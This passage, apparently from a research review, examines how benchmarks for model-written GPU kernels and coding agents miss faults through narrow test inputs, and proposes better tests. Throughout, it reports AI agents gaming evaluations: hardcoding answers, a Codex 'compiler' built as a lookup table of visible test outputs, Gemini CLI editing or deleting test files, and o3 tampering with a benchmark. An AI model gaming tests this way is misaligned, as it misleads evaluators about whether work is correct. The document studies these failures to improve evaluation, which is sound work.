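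A similar effect may explain why Sarkar's default strategy exposed the faulty Triton softmax in only 38% of tests. If the lengths were 1, 3, 7, 256 and 1,025, the last would have the most padding, at 1,023 positions. But with entries spread evenly from −10 to 10, the zeros in those positions would lower each output by only about 0.09%, or at most 0.00002. Only two of the five lengths, 3 and 7, would reliably expose the fault.

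### When an uneven size is not enough

Tail faults also occur in production kernels. *RACER* (Vu and Tan, 2026) found 82 bugs in 23 libraries of GPU kernels. One is in flash-linear-attention, in a kernel that computes gradients for squared ReLU. The kernel handles 4,096 numbers per block and should write only the valid ones in the last block, but it writes all 4,096 even when the output has only 64. The 64 expected numbers are correct, and the other 4,032 overwrite whatever is next in memory.

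A test at length 64 runs the faulty code but still passes if the oracle compares only the declared output. Catching the fault requires both an uneven size and an oracle that inspects the neighbouring memory. Six of the 82 bugs are of this kind. Vu and Tan judge that comparing outputs within a tolerance would reveal only 47 of the 82 bugs, even if every possible set of tensor values were tried at a configuration that triggers each bug.

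A fault in cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for matrix operations, shows that an uneven size may not trigger a tail error. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) describes a test that multiplies matrices filled with ones, so every output entry should equal K, the number of products in each sum. At some shapes, the result falls short of K by the number of terms the library dropped. A rule with four conditions predicted every shortfall in more than 1.5 million multiplications on an H100 GPU, with no false positives.

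One condition is that the library has picked a particular internal algorithm, and another is that the whole steps of the sum divide evenly among the parallel parts, with the tail left over. Testing one odd value of K could easily miss this combination. The affected shapes also change with the type of GPU and the library, whereas Sarkar's planted faults got the same verdicts on all five GPUs. So it may be safe to test on one type of GPU for an error in a kernel's formula, but not for an error that depends on how a library divides the work.

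Matrices of ones are good for detecting this fault because any missing term changes the answer by exactly 1, much more than rounding would. They would be poor for detecting an indexing fault, because a kernel that reads the wrong entry still reads a 1.

### Number formats

Kernels often have to accept more than one number format, and a kernel can be correct in one format but wrong in another. The most common formats are 32-bit numbers (fp32) and two 16-bit formats, fp16 and bf16, which save memory and time but are less precise.

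For example, a kernel that adds up 4,096 ones, one at a time, in an fp16 running total returns 2,048. An fp16 number has 11 significant binary digits, so between 2,048 and 4,096 it can represent only even whole numbers, and 2,048 + 1 rounds back to 2,048. The usual remedy is to read fp16 inputs but keep the running total in fp32.

The faulty kernel adds up the ones correctly at any length up to 2,048, so a check that varies the format but uses only short inputs misses the fault. A check that uses long inputs only in fp32 also misses it if the kernel keeps its total in the same format as its inputs.

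A check's error tolerance can hide number-format faults even when the test uses the right input size. Du and colleagues found that KernelBench's check missed 78.6% of their precision faults, by far the highest rate of any fault family. The most common change rounds each result to fp16 before storing it, and the check missed it in 169 of 183 kernels. For most numbers this rounding causes an error of at most 0.05%, while KernelBench tolerates 0.01 plus 1% of the correct value. More varied ordinary inputs would not expose the rounding, but an extreme input could, for instance one that pushes the result above 65,504, the largest number fp16 can hold. Whether such rounding is a fault depends on how much precision the specification requires.

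In Sarkar's comparison, recall was 74% whether the inputs were all 32-bit or all 16-bit. None of the ten planted faults is specific to a number format, so the experiment could not show how much varying the format helps.

### What accepted model-written kernels get wrong

Real submissions are needed to show which axes matter most in practice, because planted faults can show only that an axis is able to hide errors. Shah and Shrestha (2026), in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, audited 2,638 kernels from a public collection of model-written training examples. The system that produced the collection recorded a speedup for each kernel, which suggests it had already accepted them all. KernelBench's standard check accepts 93.7% of them.

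Shah and Shrestha first tried the verifier's separate tests on nineteen deliberately broken kernels. Of the 2,638 accepted kernels, 62.1% failed at least one test. That figure may depend on where the verifier sets its tolerances, so Shah and Shrestha also report that 1,043 of the accepted kernels (39.5%) failed in a way that involves no tolerance, such as giving different answers on repeated runs.

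When tested on inputs with NaN and infinities scattered through them, 868 of these 1,043 kernels returned a finite number somewhere the reference returned NaN or infinity. This is easy to do by accident. For instance, CUDA's standard maximum function returns 0 when it compares NaN with 0, so a ReLU kernel built on it turns NaN into 0. That can hide an error elsewhere in a model that a visible NaN would have revealed. Without this test, the tolerance-free figure falls from 39.5% to 8.7%, so most of it comes from how kernels handle NaN and infinity.

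An appendix gives the number of failures for each test. The rates count only kernels to which the test applied, and one kernel can fail several tests:

| Test | Kernels that failed | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| NaN and infinities match the reference | 868 | 34.2% |
| Correct on varied and extreme values | 608 | 23.6% |
| Correct on a new shape | 420 | 18.1% |
| Keeps a full-precision running total | 352 | 13.8% |
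| Correct in fp32, fp16 and bf16 | 287 | 11.3% |
| Same output on repeated runs | 126 | 4.9% |

New shapes exposed nearly one kernel in five, so shape is worth varying, but varying only the shape would have missed most of the faulty kernels in this collection. Non-finite inputs exposed about twice as many kernels as new shapes did. Varied values also exposed more, but that test included some long inputs, so the difference may not come from the values alone. Shah and Shrestha report that removing any single test other than the NaN test lowers the 62.1% by no more than five points. So at most about 130 kernels failed on a new shape and passed every other test.

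The axes ranked differently in a second collection. Shah and Shrestha audited 213 kernels in CUDA, NVIDIA's GPU programming language, from an archive by the company Sakana AI. All 213 failed the precision tests, but they were designed only for 32-bit numbers, so Shah and Shrestha set those failures aside. Of the 43 kernels that failed another test, 37 failed on a new shape and only one on varied values. The most important axis therefore depends on who or what wrote the kernels, so a ranking from one collection may not hold for another.

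The headline figure of 62.1% probably includes some acceptable kernels. Shah and Shrestha examined 31 disputed cases by hand and judged 16 to be broken outright, 8 to depend on the tolerance, and 7 to be out of scope. It also matters whether the specification requires a kernel to handle shapes other than the one its author had in mind.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) had audited Sakana AI's kernels earlier, in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, and found that KernelBench overstated their correctness rate by about 31 percentage points. They sampled three generated kernels for each of the benchmark's simplest tasks and asked OpenAI's o3-mini to look for possible flaws and write a test for each flaw. They checked the tests by hand, then ran them on all the kernels that Sakana AI's system had generated.

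Zhu and colleagues attribute the gap to a generator that varies only the values, not the shapes or memory layouts. A memory layout is the order in which an array's entries sit in memory, and a kernel that assumes one layout can read the wrong entries under another. Sarkar's two studies did not test different layouts either, because the software that passed arrays to the kernels always put them in the standard layout.

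However, Zhu and colleagues do not say how many of the failures came from shapes, from layouts, or from other edge cases. Their worked example is also unclear. They say that a layer-normalisation kernel reads uninitialised memory when a block has more threads than the row has entries, but in the code they print, every thread first stores a partial sum, which is zero if it had no entries to add. The fault would have to lie elsewhere, perhaps in how much memory the program reserves when it launches the kernel.

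The 31-point figure is therefore good evidence that a fixed-shape check accepted many faulty kernels from a real system, but it does not measure the effect of shape alone. Shah and Shrestha counted 37 shape failures among 213 accepted kernels, about 17%, which is closer to a measure of that effect, although their sample is smaller and comes from the same source.

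## Signs, ranges and independence of the input values

After choosing an array's shape and number format, an evaluator must choose its values. Kernel benchmarks usually draw them at random, either uniformly between 0 and 1 or from a normal distribution, which covers only a narrow set of cases. Numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 are never negative and never large, and in a big array their mean is always about 1.7 times their standard deviation. Two numbers rarely tie for the smallest value in a row of the array, and no entry depends on any other. The generator fixes all of these properties, so drawing more numbers from it does not vary them.

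### Tasks that collapse under random inputs

Holding some input dimensions fixed makes the correct output constant, so a kernel has nothing to compute. METR gives two examples of tasks with constant output, and changing the input values fixes only one of them, relu(x − 2). About one in 44 standard normal values is above 2, so a kernel that returns only zeros fails with standard normal inputs. The mean of a softmax stays constant whatever the input values are.

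METR also found tasks whose output gradually approaches a constant as arrays grow, so larger arrays make the check weaker. Loss functions, which reduce the differences between predictions and targets to one number, are an example. Suppose both arrays contain independent numbers between 0 and 1, and the loss is the mean squared difference. Each squared difference averages 1/6, and the mean of n of them typically differs from 1/6 by about 0.2/√n. For a hundred pairs that is 0.02, so a kernel that always returns 1/6 would often fail KernelBench's tolerance of about 0.01. For a million pairs it is 0.0002, and the same kernel would pass every test without reading its input.

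METR removed 45 such tasks using filters that run only the reference program, so an evaluator can apply them before anyone submits a kernel. The filters drop a task if all its outputs lie between −0.01 and 0.01, if the outputs barely change with a new random seed, or if they are nearly uniform along one dimension of the array. METR was able to keep some of the loss functions by randomising the variance of the inputs, which makes the correct loss differ from test to test.

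Randomizing the input variance exposes the kernel that always returns 1/6. It would not expose one that computes the loss from only the first tenth of a large array, because when the entries are independent, a tenth of them is a good sample of the whole at any variance.

The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab, which puts the number of removed tasks at 43, preferred to repair tasks where it could. In KernelBench v0.1, it reordered operations that had cancelled each other out. For example, one task had applied a softmax after an average had left only a single number, which made every output 1. The lab also removed constants that had pushed some outputs close to zero, and it replaced two tasks. It added an optional input generator that can draw from heavy-tailed distributions, which occasionally produce large values, and from strictly positive ones, but the generator still draws each array entry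 independently.

Some outputs remain too small even after these repairs. According to *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, an array of zeros passes KernelBench's 16-bit check on 4 of 60 single-operation tasks. The four include softmax and a task that finds the minimum along a dimension. The smallest of n uniform numbers between 0 and 1 averages 1/(n + 1), so the largest correct output in the minimum task is 0.0036. Adding 1 to every input in that task would make the check reject zeros.

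Softmax outputs average 1/n whatever the range of the inputs, so a better remedy is an oracle that divides the size of the error by the size of the correct output. An array of zeros then has an error of 100%. The same researchers made a similar mistake in the first draft of twelve tasks they wrote themselves, where one task's largest output was only 1.25 times the tolerance.

In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much flawed tasks can inflate a reported speedup. Their kernel-writing system achieved an average speedup of 3.13 on 200 KernelBench tasks, but only 1.49 when they excluded the tasks they considered contaminated. They then built robust-kbench, a benchmark that tests each kernel with several input configurations and several sets of initial weights.

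That drop does not isolate the effect of collapsed outputs, because 62 of the 88 tasks that Lange and colleagues list as contaminated are there only because a language model judged the reference program inefficient. The other 26 had outputs that were too small, too uniform or too insensitive to the input.

One reported example of cheating is a kernel that achieves a 124-fold speedup by hard-coding the result of a softmax as 1. The task averages over all channels before it applies the softmax, which leaves only one value to normalize, so the shortcut is correct for every finite input and the fault is in the task.

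### The same inputs, rescaled

Zhang and colleagues took a different approach in KernelBench-Verified. They kept the tasks and added tests. Their hidden suite runs every kernel on four versions of the standard inputs, and a kernel must pass all four:

| Version | Range, if the originals lie between 0 and 1 | Faults it should catch |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0 to 1 | Basic errors |
| Multiplied by 3 | 0 to 3 | Overflow and growing rounding errors |
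| Multiplied by 0.01 | 0 to 0.01 | Underflow and division by a tiny variance |
| Multiplied by −1 | −1 to 0 | Shortcuts that need positive inputs |

Zhang and colleagues counted the tasks on which at least one of seven models had written a kernel that passed the standard inputs but failed the suite. Their second correction let PyTorch use the GPU's fast matrix-multiplication units, as it usually would in practice. They counted this correction as affecting a task if it at least halved some model's speedup.

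| Correction that affected the task | Share of the 250 tasks |
|---|---|
| Hidden inputs only | 11.6% |
| Faster baseline only | 21.2% |
| Both | 2.4% |
| Neither | 64.8% |

The hidden inputs therefore mattered on 35 of the 250 tasks (14%). These included 26 of the 100 single-operation tasks but only 9 of the 150 longer ones. A likely reason is that longer tasks often begin by multiplying the input by random weights of both signs, so later operations receive positive and negative numbers even when the input is all positive.

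Negating the inputs caught the most failures, including the ReLU kernel that returned its input unchanged. About 30% of these failures also appeared under one of the two scalings, so the scalings mostly found different faults.

The four versions also helped separate flawed tasks from flawed inputs. Zhang and colleagues ran each reference program with three random seeds on every version and looked for outputs that never changed. On the standard inputs alone, this check flagged many sound tasks. For example, relu(x − 2) is constant for numbers between 0 and 1, but not after tripling, when a third of the entries exceed 2. Only the three tasks whose correct output is always zero stayed constant on all four versions.

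Tripling is still a mild change of magnitude. Shah and Shrestha's audit included a kernel that normalises numbers by their typical size. KernelBench's check had accepted this kernel, but it returned NaN on inputs of a million.

Rescaling the inputs also leaves the ratio of their mean to their spread unchanged. GPT-5.5 wrote a normalisation kernel that computes the variance as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. It passed on the standard inputs but was off by 0.236 when they were tripled and by 0.089 when they were shrunk. Zhang and colleagues attribute these errors to the formula, which loses precision when it subtracts two nearly equal numbers.

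But tripling the numbers multiplies both terms by nine, so it should barely change the relative error. These tests may have worked because other steps in the task do not scale with the input. Adding a large constant to every entry is a more direct test. The variance of 10,000, 10,001 and 10,002 is 2/3, but the formula gives 0 in 32-bit arithmetic.

### Kernels that pass all the rescaled tests

Zhang and colleagues then looked for wrong kernels that the suite had missed. They had two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, read the code of each of the 453 kernels that passed the suite and still ran faster than PyTorch. Three of the kernels that both models flagged show what the four versions have in common.

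The hinge loss compares a classifier's predictions p with targets t, which are +1 or −1, by taking the mean of max(0, 1 − p·t). In the KernelBench task, the predictions form a 32,768 × 32,768 array, and the prediction in row r and column c should be compared with target c. A kernel written by Moonshot AI's model Kimi K2.6 uses target r instead.

The kernel passes because the predictions are independent of the targets. The right and wrong pairings match the same share of the predictions with +1, and the predictions in those two shares have similar distributions. On the standard inputs, the resulting losses typically differ by about 0.00001, far below the tolerance.

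Scaling the inputs changes both losses in the same way. Negation has no effect here because the suite multiplies every floating-point array, including the targets, by −1, so each product p·t stays the same.

The kernel returns the wrong loss when the predictions depend on the targets. Suppose an input has two rows and two columns, the targets are 1 and −1, and every prediction is 1 in the first column and 0 in the second. The correct terms are 0 and 1 in both rows, so the correct loss is 0.5. The kernel computes 0 and 1 in the first row but 2 and 1 in the second, so it returns 1. Such inputs are common, since any useful classifier makes predictions that agree with the targets.

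Shrinking the array would also help. With independent random inputs and 100 rows and columns, the typical gap grows to 0.004, which is enough to fail most tests.

The kernel's use of the wrong target looks more like an ordinary indexing mistake than an exploit. Zhang and colleagues say that the model exploited its knowledge that the predictions are all positive, but the kernel would pass just as well with predictions of both signs, and reading the right target would take little extra time.

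In a cumulative product, each output is the product of all the entries so far in its row. GPT-5.5's kernel first fills the output with zeros, then stops processing a row once the running product is exactly zero. With inputs between 0 and 1, the product becomes too small for a 32-bit number after roughly 100 of the 32,768 entries, so the kernel skips nearly all the work. It was 4.3 times as fast as PyTorch.

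Zhang and colleagues wrongly claim both that the product shrinks to zero on all four versions and that long runs of numbers above 1 would break the kernel. The logarithm of a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 3 averages about 0.1, so the product grows on the tripled inputs and overflows after around 900 entries. They report in a footnote that the tripled version of this task was dropped because the reference program returned NaN, infinity or an error, so the kernel passed only three versions.

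Numbers above 1 don't cause errors either, because the kernel stops only at an exact zero, and zero times any finite number is zero. Every entry in the tests is finite. For the row (0, ∞), the correct output is 0 and then NaN, since zero times infinity is undefined, but the kernel returns 0 twice. Shah and Shrestha's test with NaN and infinities covers this axis. The kernel is wrong only if the specification includes such inputs.

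The inputs also flatter its speed. On a row of ones, the product never reaches zero and the shortcut saves nothing.

NetVLAD, a method for summarising an image, assigns the image's features to clusters and computes one vector for each cluster. It scales each vector to length 1, joins them end to end, and scales the result to length 1 again. Joining 32 vectors of length 1 gives a vector of length √32, so a kernel by Gemini 3 Flash divides by √32 instead of computing the length.

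That is right as long as every cluster receives some features. Random features with independent entries are statistically alike, so they spread over all the clusters, even when rescaled.

The kernel gives wrong results for an image whose features all belong to one cluster. The other 31 vectors are practically zero, so the joined vector already has length 1, and the kernel returns numbers that are 5.7 times too small. A single empty cluster would probably not reveal the error. It makes the kernel's outputs about 1.6% too small, and since the result has 16,384 entries of around 0.008 each, the typical error is about 0.0001, well within the tolerance of 0.001.

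### How many faulty kernels got through

The two models agreed in flagging six of the 453 kernels. Zhang and colleagues reviewed these and cleared two, which only fixed a loop to the tested size. They counted the other four (0.9%) as hacks. Three are described above. The fourth is for a network that processes a sequence step by step from a random initial state. The kernel starts from zeros instead, and after 512 steps the difference has shrunk below the tolerance. A much shorter sequence would probably reveal the difference.

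The 0.9% figure counts hacks, not errors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone flagged eight more kernels, which Zhang and colleagues describe as incorrect algebraic simplifications that stay within tolerance on all tested inputs. Including them raises the total to 12, or 2.6%.

GPT-5.5 alone flagged another 34 kernels, mostly over NaN and similar edge cases, which Zhang and colleagues excluded as arguable. This seems inconsistent with counting the cumulative-product kernel, which fails only on such inputs. All of these counts omit any faulty kernel that neither model flagged.

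Zhang and colleagues asked the models to redo the four tasks with hacks, this time without showing them the test inputs or sizes, and none of the new kernels had the old fault. This is encouraging, but the sample is small, and if the hinge-loss kernel was a simple mistake, a second attempt might have avoided it anyway.

### What rescaling leaves unchanged

Multiplying every entry by the same number cannot make independent entries dependent. If X and Y are two inputs and c is any number other than zero, then

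corr(cX, cY) = corr(X, Y),

where corr is the correlation, which measures how closely two quantities vary together. A suite could therefore add a hundred more scale factors and still miss the hinge-loss kernel.

Rescaling does not normally create ties either, and a kernel that METR published as a sample of its agent's work shows why ties matter. The kernel finds the position of the smallest number in each column of an array. According to a comment in its code, it picks the earliest position in a tie, as PyTorch does. It assigns rows to 32 threads in turn, so thread 0 handles rows 0, 32, 64 and so on, counting from 0. Each thread finds the minimum among its own rows, and the threads then compare results. If two results are equal, the kernel keeps the one from the lower-numbered thread, even if its row comes later.

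Suppose a column contains ones except for zeros in rows 1 and 32. The right answer is 1, but thread 0 holds row 32, thread 1 holds row 1, and the kernel breaks the tie in favor of thread 0, so it returns 32. Random normal numbers almost never tie for the minimum, which explains how the kernel could pass tests that use them.

Numerical analysts have long known about this limitation. Edelman and Rao (2005), in *Random matrix theory*, call random matrices "very special matrices" and point out that they become more predictable as they grow. For example, the condition number, which measures how much solving a system of equations can magnify errors in its inputs, is below 10n for about 80% of large random n-by-n matrices. The 10-by-10 Hilbert matrix, whose entry in row i and column j is 1/(i + j − 1), has a condition number of about 16 trillion. A solver could fail on every matrix with a condition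 number that large and still pass any realistic number of random tests.

Edelman and Rao advise people who test numerical libraries to choose a range of matrices deliberately instead of relying on randomness. An evaluator can do the same for a loss function with little effort. Making the predictions large where the targets are positive and small elsewhere exposes the hinge-loss kernel. Filling the two halves of each array from different distributions exposes a kernel that reads only the first tenth.

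## Random splits and new combinations of features in tests of coding agents

A coding agent is a language model that edits files, runs programs and revises its work over many steps. The programs it writes usually do more than a kernel, so their inputs can differ in more ways. Some evaluators hide a random part of an existing set of test cases from the agent. Others write separate hidden tests that combine features the visible tests cover one at a time.

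### Hiding 30% of the cases at random

*EvilGenie* follows the first design. It uses 154 hard programming-contest problems from LiveCodeBench, a public benchmark that supplies test cases for each one. The agent has ten minutes to work in a folder that holds the problem statement, a test script and a file of test cases. The developers remove a random 30% of the cases, up to ten, and do not tell the agent that hidden cases exist.

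On nine of the problems, the supplied cases contain an error or reject answers that the problem statement allows. The developers report those separately. Results for the other 145 were:

| Agent | Genuine and right | Genuine but wrong | Heuristic | Hardcoded | Edited test file | Deleted test file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5) | 77.2% | 21.4% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4) | 42.1% | 35.2% | 20.7% | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
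| Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 58.6% | 37.2% | 0% | 0% | 0.7% | 3.4% |

A heuristic solution here works for many test cases without solving the problem in general. For example, one of Claude Code's solutions searches exhaustively when the input is small and returns 0 when it is large. Hardcoding was much more common on the nine flawed problems, where Codex did it four times, Claude Code three times and Gemini CLI twice. Some of those problems were almost impossible to pass any other way.

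Claude Code wrote 30 heuristic solutions for the 145 sound problems, and 24 of these solutions failed a visible case. The hidden cases caught only three of the other six. The developers attribute the three misses to a poor distribution of test cases in LiveCodeBench. Two hardcoded solutions to the sound problems also passed every visible case, but the hidden cases caught both.

Language models that read the submitted code were much better at spotting heuristics. The developers checked 27 flagged submissions by hand and assumed that the unflagged ones were legitimate, so more than three heuristics may have passed everything. All three agents date from 2025. The May 2026 revision adds newer models but uses only a language model to judge them, so it gives no newer figures for the hidden cases.

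### What a random split inherits

Suppose the original set has N cases, a wrong solution fails on m of them, and the evaluator hides h at random. If the solution does not depend on which cases are visible, it passes all the visible ones only when all m failures are among the hidden cases. The chance of that is roughly

(h/N)^m.

With 30 cases, of which 9 are hidden, the exact chances are:

| Cases in the source that the solution fails | Fails a visible case | Fails only hidden cases | Passes everything |
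|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 1 | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 8.3% | 0% |
| 3 | 97.9% | 2.1% | 0% |

A wrong solution passes every visible and hidden case only if no case in the source exposes it, and then it passes under every split. Every hidden case comes from the source, so if the source has only short inputs, the hidden cases are short too. Hiding a larger share of the cases or splitting again with a new random seed does not help, just as extra draws do not help when q is zero in the survival formula.

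If the source contains cases that expose the error, at least one of them is usually visible. This may be why EvilGenie reports only a minimal improvement from hidden cases.

The calculation does not apply to a solution that the agent has fitted to the visible cases. Even a few hidden cases will expose a program that only stores the answers to the visible ones, so a random split is an easy and effective test for memorised answers.

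### Fixed axes in developers' own tests

Tests that people write for real software also leave some input dimensions fixed. SWE-bench asks agents to repair reported problems in Python projects and grades each code change with tests that the project's developers wrote alongside their own fix. Those tests often check only behavior close to the reported problem.

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) examines a task involving PolyFit, a function in the plotting library seaborn that fits a polynomial curve to a set of points. The repaired function had to handle missing values. An IBM agent's patch removed missing values from x and y separately, then raised an error if the two lists had different lengths. It passed because the original test has missing values in both variables. The patch failed when the researchers added a test with a value missing only in x.

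Even a test with missing values in both variables could expose the patch, provided the values were missing from different rows. Suppose a test uses five points on the line y = x, from (1, 1) to (5, 5), with the first x and the last y deleted. The three complete points still lie on y = x. The patch would keep 2, 3, 4, 5 for x and 1, 2, 3, 4 for y, pair them in that order, and fit the line y = x − 1 without an error message. As with the decision tables of Budd and colleagues, a tester who checked each variable alone would find nothing held fixed in the original test.

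UTBoost, the tool that produced the added test, uses GPT-4o to write new tests and looks for patches that behave differently from the developers' fix. Two of the researchers then reviewed each difference and found inadequate tests in 23 of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the benchmark, and in 26 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which 93 software developers helped screen.

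On those tasks, 170 of the 599 passing patches in Lite (28.4%) and 92 of the 584 in Verified (15.7%) were wrong. Because these tasks were already known to have weak tests, the rates do not estimate the share of wrong patches in the whole benchmark. The paper's higher totals of 176 and 169 include patches that passed because SWE-bench's software parsed the test logs incorrectly.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found many more wrong patches than earlier work by strengthening the tests in SWE-bench Verified. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches (19.8%) that had passed the original ones, and the leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. Data type was one of the input dimensions the original tests did not vary. In a task from the web framework Django, the original test used only text passwords, so 25 patches passed that fail when the password is a number.

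On 53 tasks, some of the new tests were too strict at first because they required details specific to the developers' own fix, so the researchers revised or removed them. Excluding those tasks lowers the number of rejected patches to 1,683, or 15.2%.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe to Generate*, tested the same leading agent with a tool called PROBE. The agent's score fell by 6.4 points, compared with 16.6 under SWE-ABS. PROBE rewrites the developers' fix in equivalent ways and discards any new test that a rewritten version fails. This probably prevents some false alarms, but PROBE also misses real errors. Of the patches from ten agents, PROBE rejected 329 and UTBoost rejected 129, but only 14 patches failed both.

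A patch can behave differently from the developers' fix and still be correct. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study in which reviewers examined 77 such patches. They judged 22 incorrect and four correct, and could not decide on the other 51. The share of wrong patches in SWE-bench Verified is therefore still uncertain, although the Django and seaborn cases are clear.

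PROBE also looks for gaps in the original tests by making small changes to the developers' fix and checking whether the changed program still passes. At least one changed program passed on 385 of the 500 tasks (77%). Some of these programs may behave exactly like the developers' fix, so a firmer figure is the 211 tasks (42%) for which PROBE kept a test that distinguishes a changed program from the fix.

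Li and colleagues reviewed 77 of the tasks by hand and attributed the problem in 43 (55.8%) to tests that covered too few kinds of input. They also examined 66 of the agents' rejected patches. Better-chosen inputs had exposed 36 of these, while 27 (40.9%) failed only under tests that passed data through several parts of the program.

One of those 27 came from a Django task that changes the output of the function escape. A second function, urlize, reads that output, so it has to change too. An agent changed only escape, and the original test didn't check urlize. Testing escape alone on new inputs would not have revealed the error.

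### Hiding new combinations

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) bases its hidden tests on combinations of features. It has 30 tasks, ranging from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000 lines. For each task, the agent receives a written specification and visible tests that each cover one feature. In the database task, one visible test joins two tables and another groups rows. A hidden test might do both in one query and then filter the groups.

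The benchmark's main measure is the gap between the two pass rates:

Δ = visible pass rate − hidden pass rate.

The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but many did much worse on the hidden ones. At the 90th percentile of runs, the gap between visible and hidden pass rates grows by about 27 percentage points (28 according to the abstract) for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program. Program size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

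In the most extreme example, OpenAI's Codex wrote a C "compiler" that only recognises the visible test programs and emits code that prints their stored outputs. Codex had generated these outputs with an existing compiler and saved them in a 2,900-line lookup table. This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search procedure kept whichever version scored best on the visible tests.

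Any unseen program would have exposed the lookup table, even without a new combination of features. New combinations were needed to catch a database that passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. It handled each kind of query in separate code, and the pieces did not share information about columns and tables. A random split of the single-feature tests would have missed this flaw.

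### Whether a gap shows reward hacking

Zhao and colleagues call Δ the reward hacking gap. They argue that the hidden tests add no new requirements, so a program that meets the specification would pass both sets, and any positive gap shows that the agent gamed the visible tests. If the tests are sound, a program that meets the specification would pass both sets. But a positive gap doesn't prove gaming, because an agent that isn't gaming the tests can still write a program with bugs.

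Suppose an agent gets each feature right 95% of the time, independently of the others. It passes 95% of single-feature tests but only about 77% (0.95⁵) of tests that need five features, which is a gap of 18 points without any gaming. Bugs in how features interact can make the gap larger. If every feature works alone but each pair has an independent 5% chance of clashing, a five-feature test involves ten pairs and succeeds about 60% (0.95¹⁰) of the time, a gap of 40 points.

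Larger programs have more features that can clash, so honest errors could also explain why the gap grows with size. The researchers also found larger gaps for weaker models, as one would expect if those models make more mistakes. They concede that the database's separate pieces of code were not a deliberate hack, and report that deliberate exploits were rare among the programs they inspected.

Zhao and colleagues also added combination tests to the visible set. The database gap fell from 35 points to 9, which suggests that the agent could combine the features but had lacked a visible test that required it. However, that task has only 11 hidden tests, so each accounts for about nine points. The gap rose by 25 points on the C compiler task and barely changed on several others. They suggest that some combinations were hard to implement.

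A compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 built under human supervision is further evidence against equating the gap between visible and hidden test scores with hacking. Its developers tested it on a standard collection of more than 900 C programs, all of which it handles correctly. On SpecBench it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Nearly all of the 14.5-point gap came from invalid programs that the compiler accepted when it should have rejected them, such as one that defines the same variable twice. The standard collection contains only valid programs, so it could not expose this error. New combinations of valid features would not have exposed it either.

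Agents also overestimate their work when they are given no tests to exploit. In *FeatureArc* (2026), agents add features to a program in stages. The agent's own final tests passed in 73.8% of stages, but only 52.7% of those stages passed the hidden tests for the new features, barely more than the 50.4% for all stages.

Allowing more rounds of revision does not help unless a visible test fails. *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026) describes a web-address validator that passed every visible check but failed on hidden families of addresses, including ones with many subdomains. In one of the paper's experiments, all 55 programs passed the visible tests on the first attempt, so the model revised none of them, but five failed the hidden tests.

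Conversely, an agent can game a test without producing a gap between its pass rates on the visible and hidden tests. In *Building to the Test* (2026), researchers asked agents for a software library and let them use the test suite while they worked. The agents built the tested behaviour into a throwaway demonstration program and left the library unused or missing. If the hidden tests also examine only the demonstration, both pass rates can be high.

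Δ is still a useful warning that visible results overstate how well a program works. To find out why, an evaluator has to look at the code or at how the agent produced it.

### Hacks that correctness tests miss

GSO, a benchmark in which agents try to speed up real software libraries, adds such an inspection. Its hack detector gives GPT-5 the tests, an expert's patch and the agent's patch, prompts it several times to judge whether the agent gamed the benchmark, and takes the majority verdict. The developers tuned the detector by checking hundreds of flagged hacks by hand.

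The detector judged about 30% of all attempts to be hacks. Correctness tests stopped some of these, but 18% of all attempts were hacks that passed the tests. For OpenAI's o3, the share was 30%. GSO also requires a patch to achieve at least 95% of the expert's speedup, and only 1 to 5% of attempts were hacks that also met this requirement.

One of the hacks shows how a test can include random inputs and still miss a shortcut. A data library can fetch rows much faster when their numbers are consecutive. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a patch that detects this quickly by checking only the first, middle and last numbers. When asked for rows 0, 1, 2, 7 and 4, the patched library treats them as consecutive and returns row 3 instead of row 7.

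GSO tested consecutive, reversed and random row numbers. If a test draws five different row numbers at random from 1,000, those three positions have about a one-in-a-million chance of fitting the pattern, but changing the fourth number in a consecutive run exposes the error immediately.

Other hacks in GSO's count are not wrong in this sense. GPT-5 replaced the calculation of exponentials in a 16-bit format with a table covering all 65,536 possible inputs. No new number in that format would expose the hack, and the developers objected to it because it sped up only the case some tests measured. In another attempt, o3 tampered with the benchmark by making it run a different copy of the library. We can therefore infer little from the 18% about how many more hacks better inputs would catch.

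Some hacks do show which test the benchmark lacked. Gemini 2.5 Pro sped up Pydantic, a library for checking data, by deleting code that lets users save certain objects to a file, and no test tried to save one. *SWE-Gate* (2026) adds a second set of tests to check that a repair meets constraints beyond fixing the reported problem. Of 644 patches that passed the functional tests, 221 (34.3%) failed the second set.

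## Generating varied inputs and checking them without an answer key

A program with 30 features has 435 pairs of features and 4,060 groups of three, too many to write hidden tests for by hand. A generator can produce these combinations automatically, but not their correct outputs, so the evaluator also needs a way to check outputs without an answer key.

### Properties and generators

*Property-based testing* generates varied inputs and checks the results without an answer key. The tester writes a *property*, a condition that must hold for every valid input, and a tool checks it on many random inputs. *QuickCheck* (Claessen and Hughes, 2000) introduced such a tool for the programming language Haskell. Hypothesis is a similar library for Python.

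One of their example properties concerns reversing lists:

reverse(xs ++ ys) = reverse(ys) ++ reverse(xs),

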